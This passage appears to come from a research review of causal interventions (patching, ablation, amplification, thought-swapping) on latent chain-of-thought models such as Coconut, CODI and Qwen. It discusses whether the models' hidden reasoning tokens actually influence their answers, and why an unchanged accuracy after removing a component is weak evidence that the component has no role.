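| Learned vectors, no recurrence | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut did not need its thoughts for the graph task, but its arithmetic performance dropped without them. Part of this drop may come from the unfamiliar format. The version trained on mixed stages improved without thoughts, perhaps because it had also trained on examples with fewer thoughts and more written steps.

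Patching avoids this problem because the thoughts stay in place. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different prompt and inserted the thoughts from the original prompt. In the graph task, this did not restore the original output at all. In arithmetic, patching all the thoughts restored the output better than patching the prompt did, in both Coconut and CODI, so the thoughts in that task do carry information about the particular problem.

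Aswal and colleagues also amplified the directions in each thought to which the training loss was most sensitive, by up to 100 times. On the graph task, this changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. But while such extreme values can show that thoughts are able to change the answer, they are weak evidence of how much thoughts affect it at their normal size.

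Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between unrelated questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A Coconut version of Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. They conclude that the thoughts have very little influence. However, swapping thoughts changed 17.9% of Coconut's answers, with gains and losses cancelling out. The model had also learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles rather than on questions like these.

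Other experiments changed only some of the thoughts. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six thoughts to zero at a time in Coconut and CODI. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several of the models on GSM8K, but mostly under 10% on common-sense questions. Some thoughts mattered much more than others. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) kept the first few thoughts and dropped the rest. Answers changed less often as it kept more thoughts, which the paper takes as evidence that the early ones are critical. But keeping more thoughts also means dropping fewer, so the same trend would appear if every thought mattered equally.

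### When the intervention changes nothing

If a model can get an answer by either of two routes, blocking one leaves its accuracy unchanged even if it normally uses both. This happened in the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, where removing the output of three recurrent layers left accuracy at 100%, although transplanting their states redirected 99% of answers. Unchanged accuracy after removing a component therefore shows that the model can answer those prompts without it, but not that the component normally has no effect.

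Replacing the component with a conflicting value is a better test than removing it, because the two routes then lead to different answers. The test can still miss the component's role if the other route determines the output. On the graph task, both removing and replacing Coconut's thoughts had almost no effect. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone that the model normally gets its answer from the prompt.

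A researcher can also replace many states at once. Merin did this in Qwen2.5-7B on problems such as "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, a?", which the model answered without writing any steps. Merin paired problems that had different values of b but the same final answer, then replaced one problem's whole state with the other's at all five tokens between b's equation and the token before the answer, after every layer. If the model were carrying b through these tokens, it would combine one problem's b with the other's remaining number and give a new answer. That happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the input digit itself. So the model does not carry b as a separate value through those tokens.

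Both problems in each of these pairs had the same answer, so the test could not show whether a finished answer was passing through the same tokens. When Merin used pairs with different answers, the patch produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so those tokens may still carry a weak early form of the answer.

Precise patches can also miss a value that the model uses. Merin trained five small transformers on a task that requires an unwritten intermediate value, then removed from the clamp any directions shared with copies of the inputs. This left only 26% to 44% of the value's directions, and the clamp detected the value's use in three of the five models. In one of the other two, the corrected clamp gave the result "unused", although the uncorrected clamp changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

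Merin checked whether the clamp could detect a signal as weak as the one for a + b in Ouro. Merin added noise to the data used to find the directions in the small models, which reduced the signal to about that level, and the clamp still changed the answer in 44% to 98% of pairs. But the noise affected only the search for the directions. The small models still stored the value strongly, so the check does not show that the clamp would detect a value that Ouro stores weakly.
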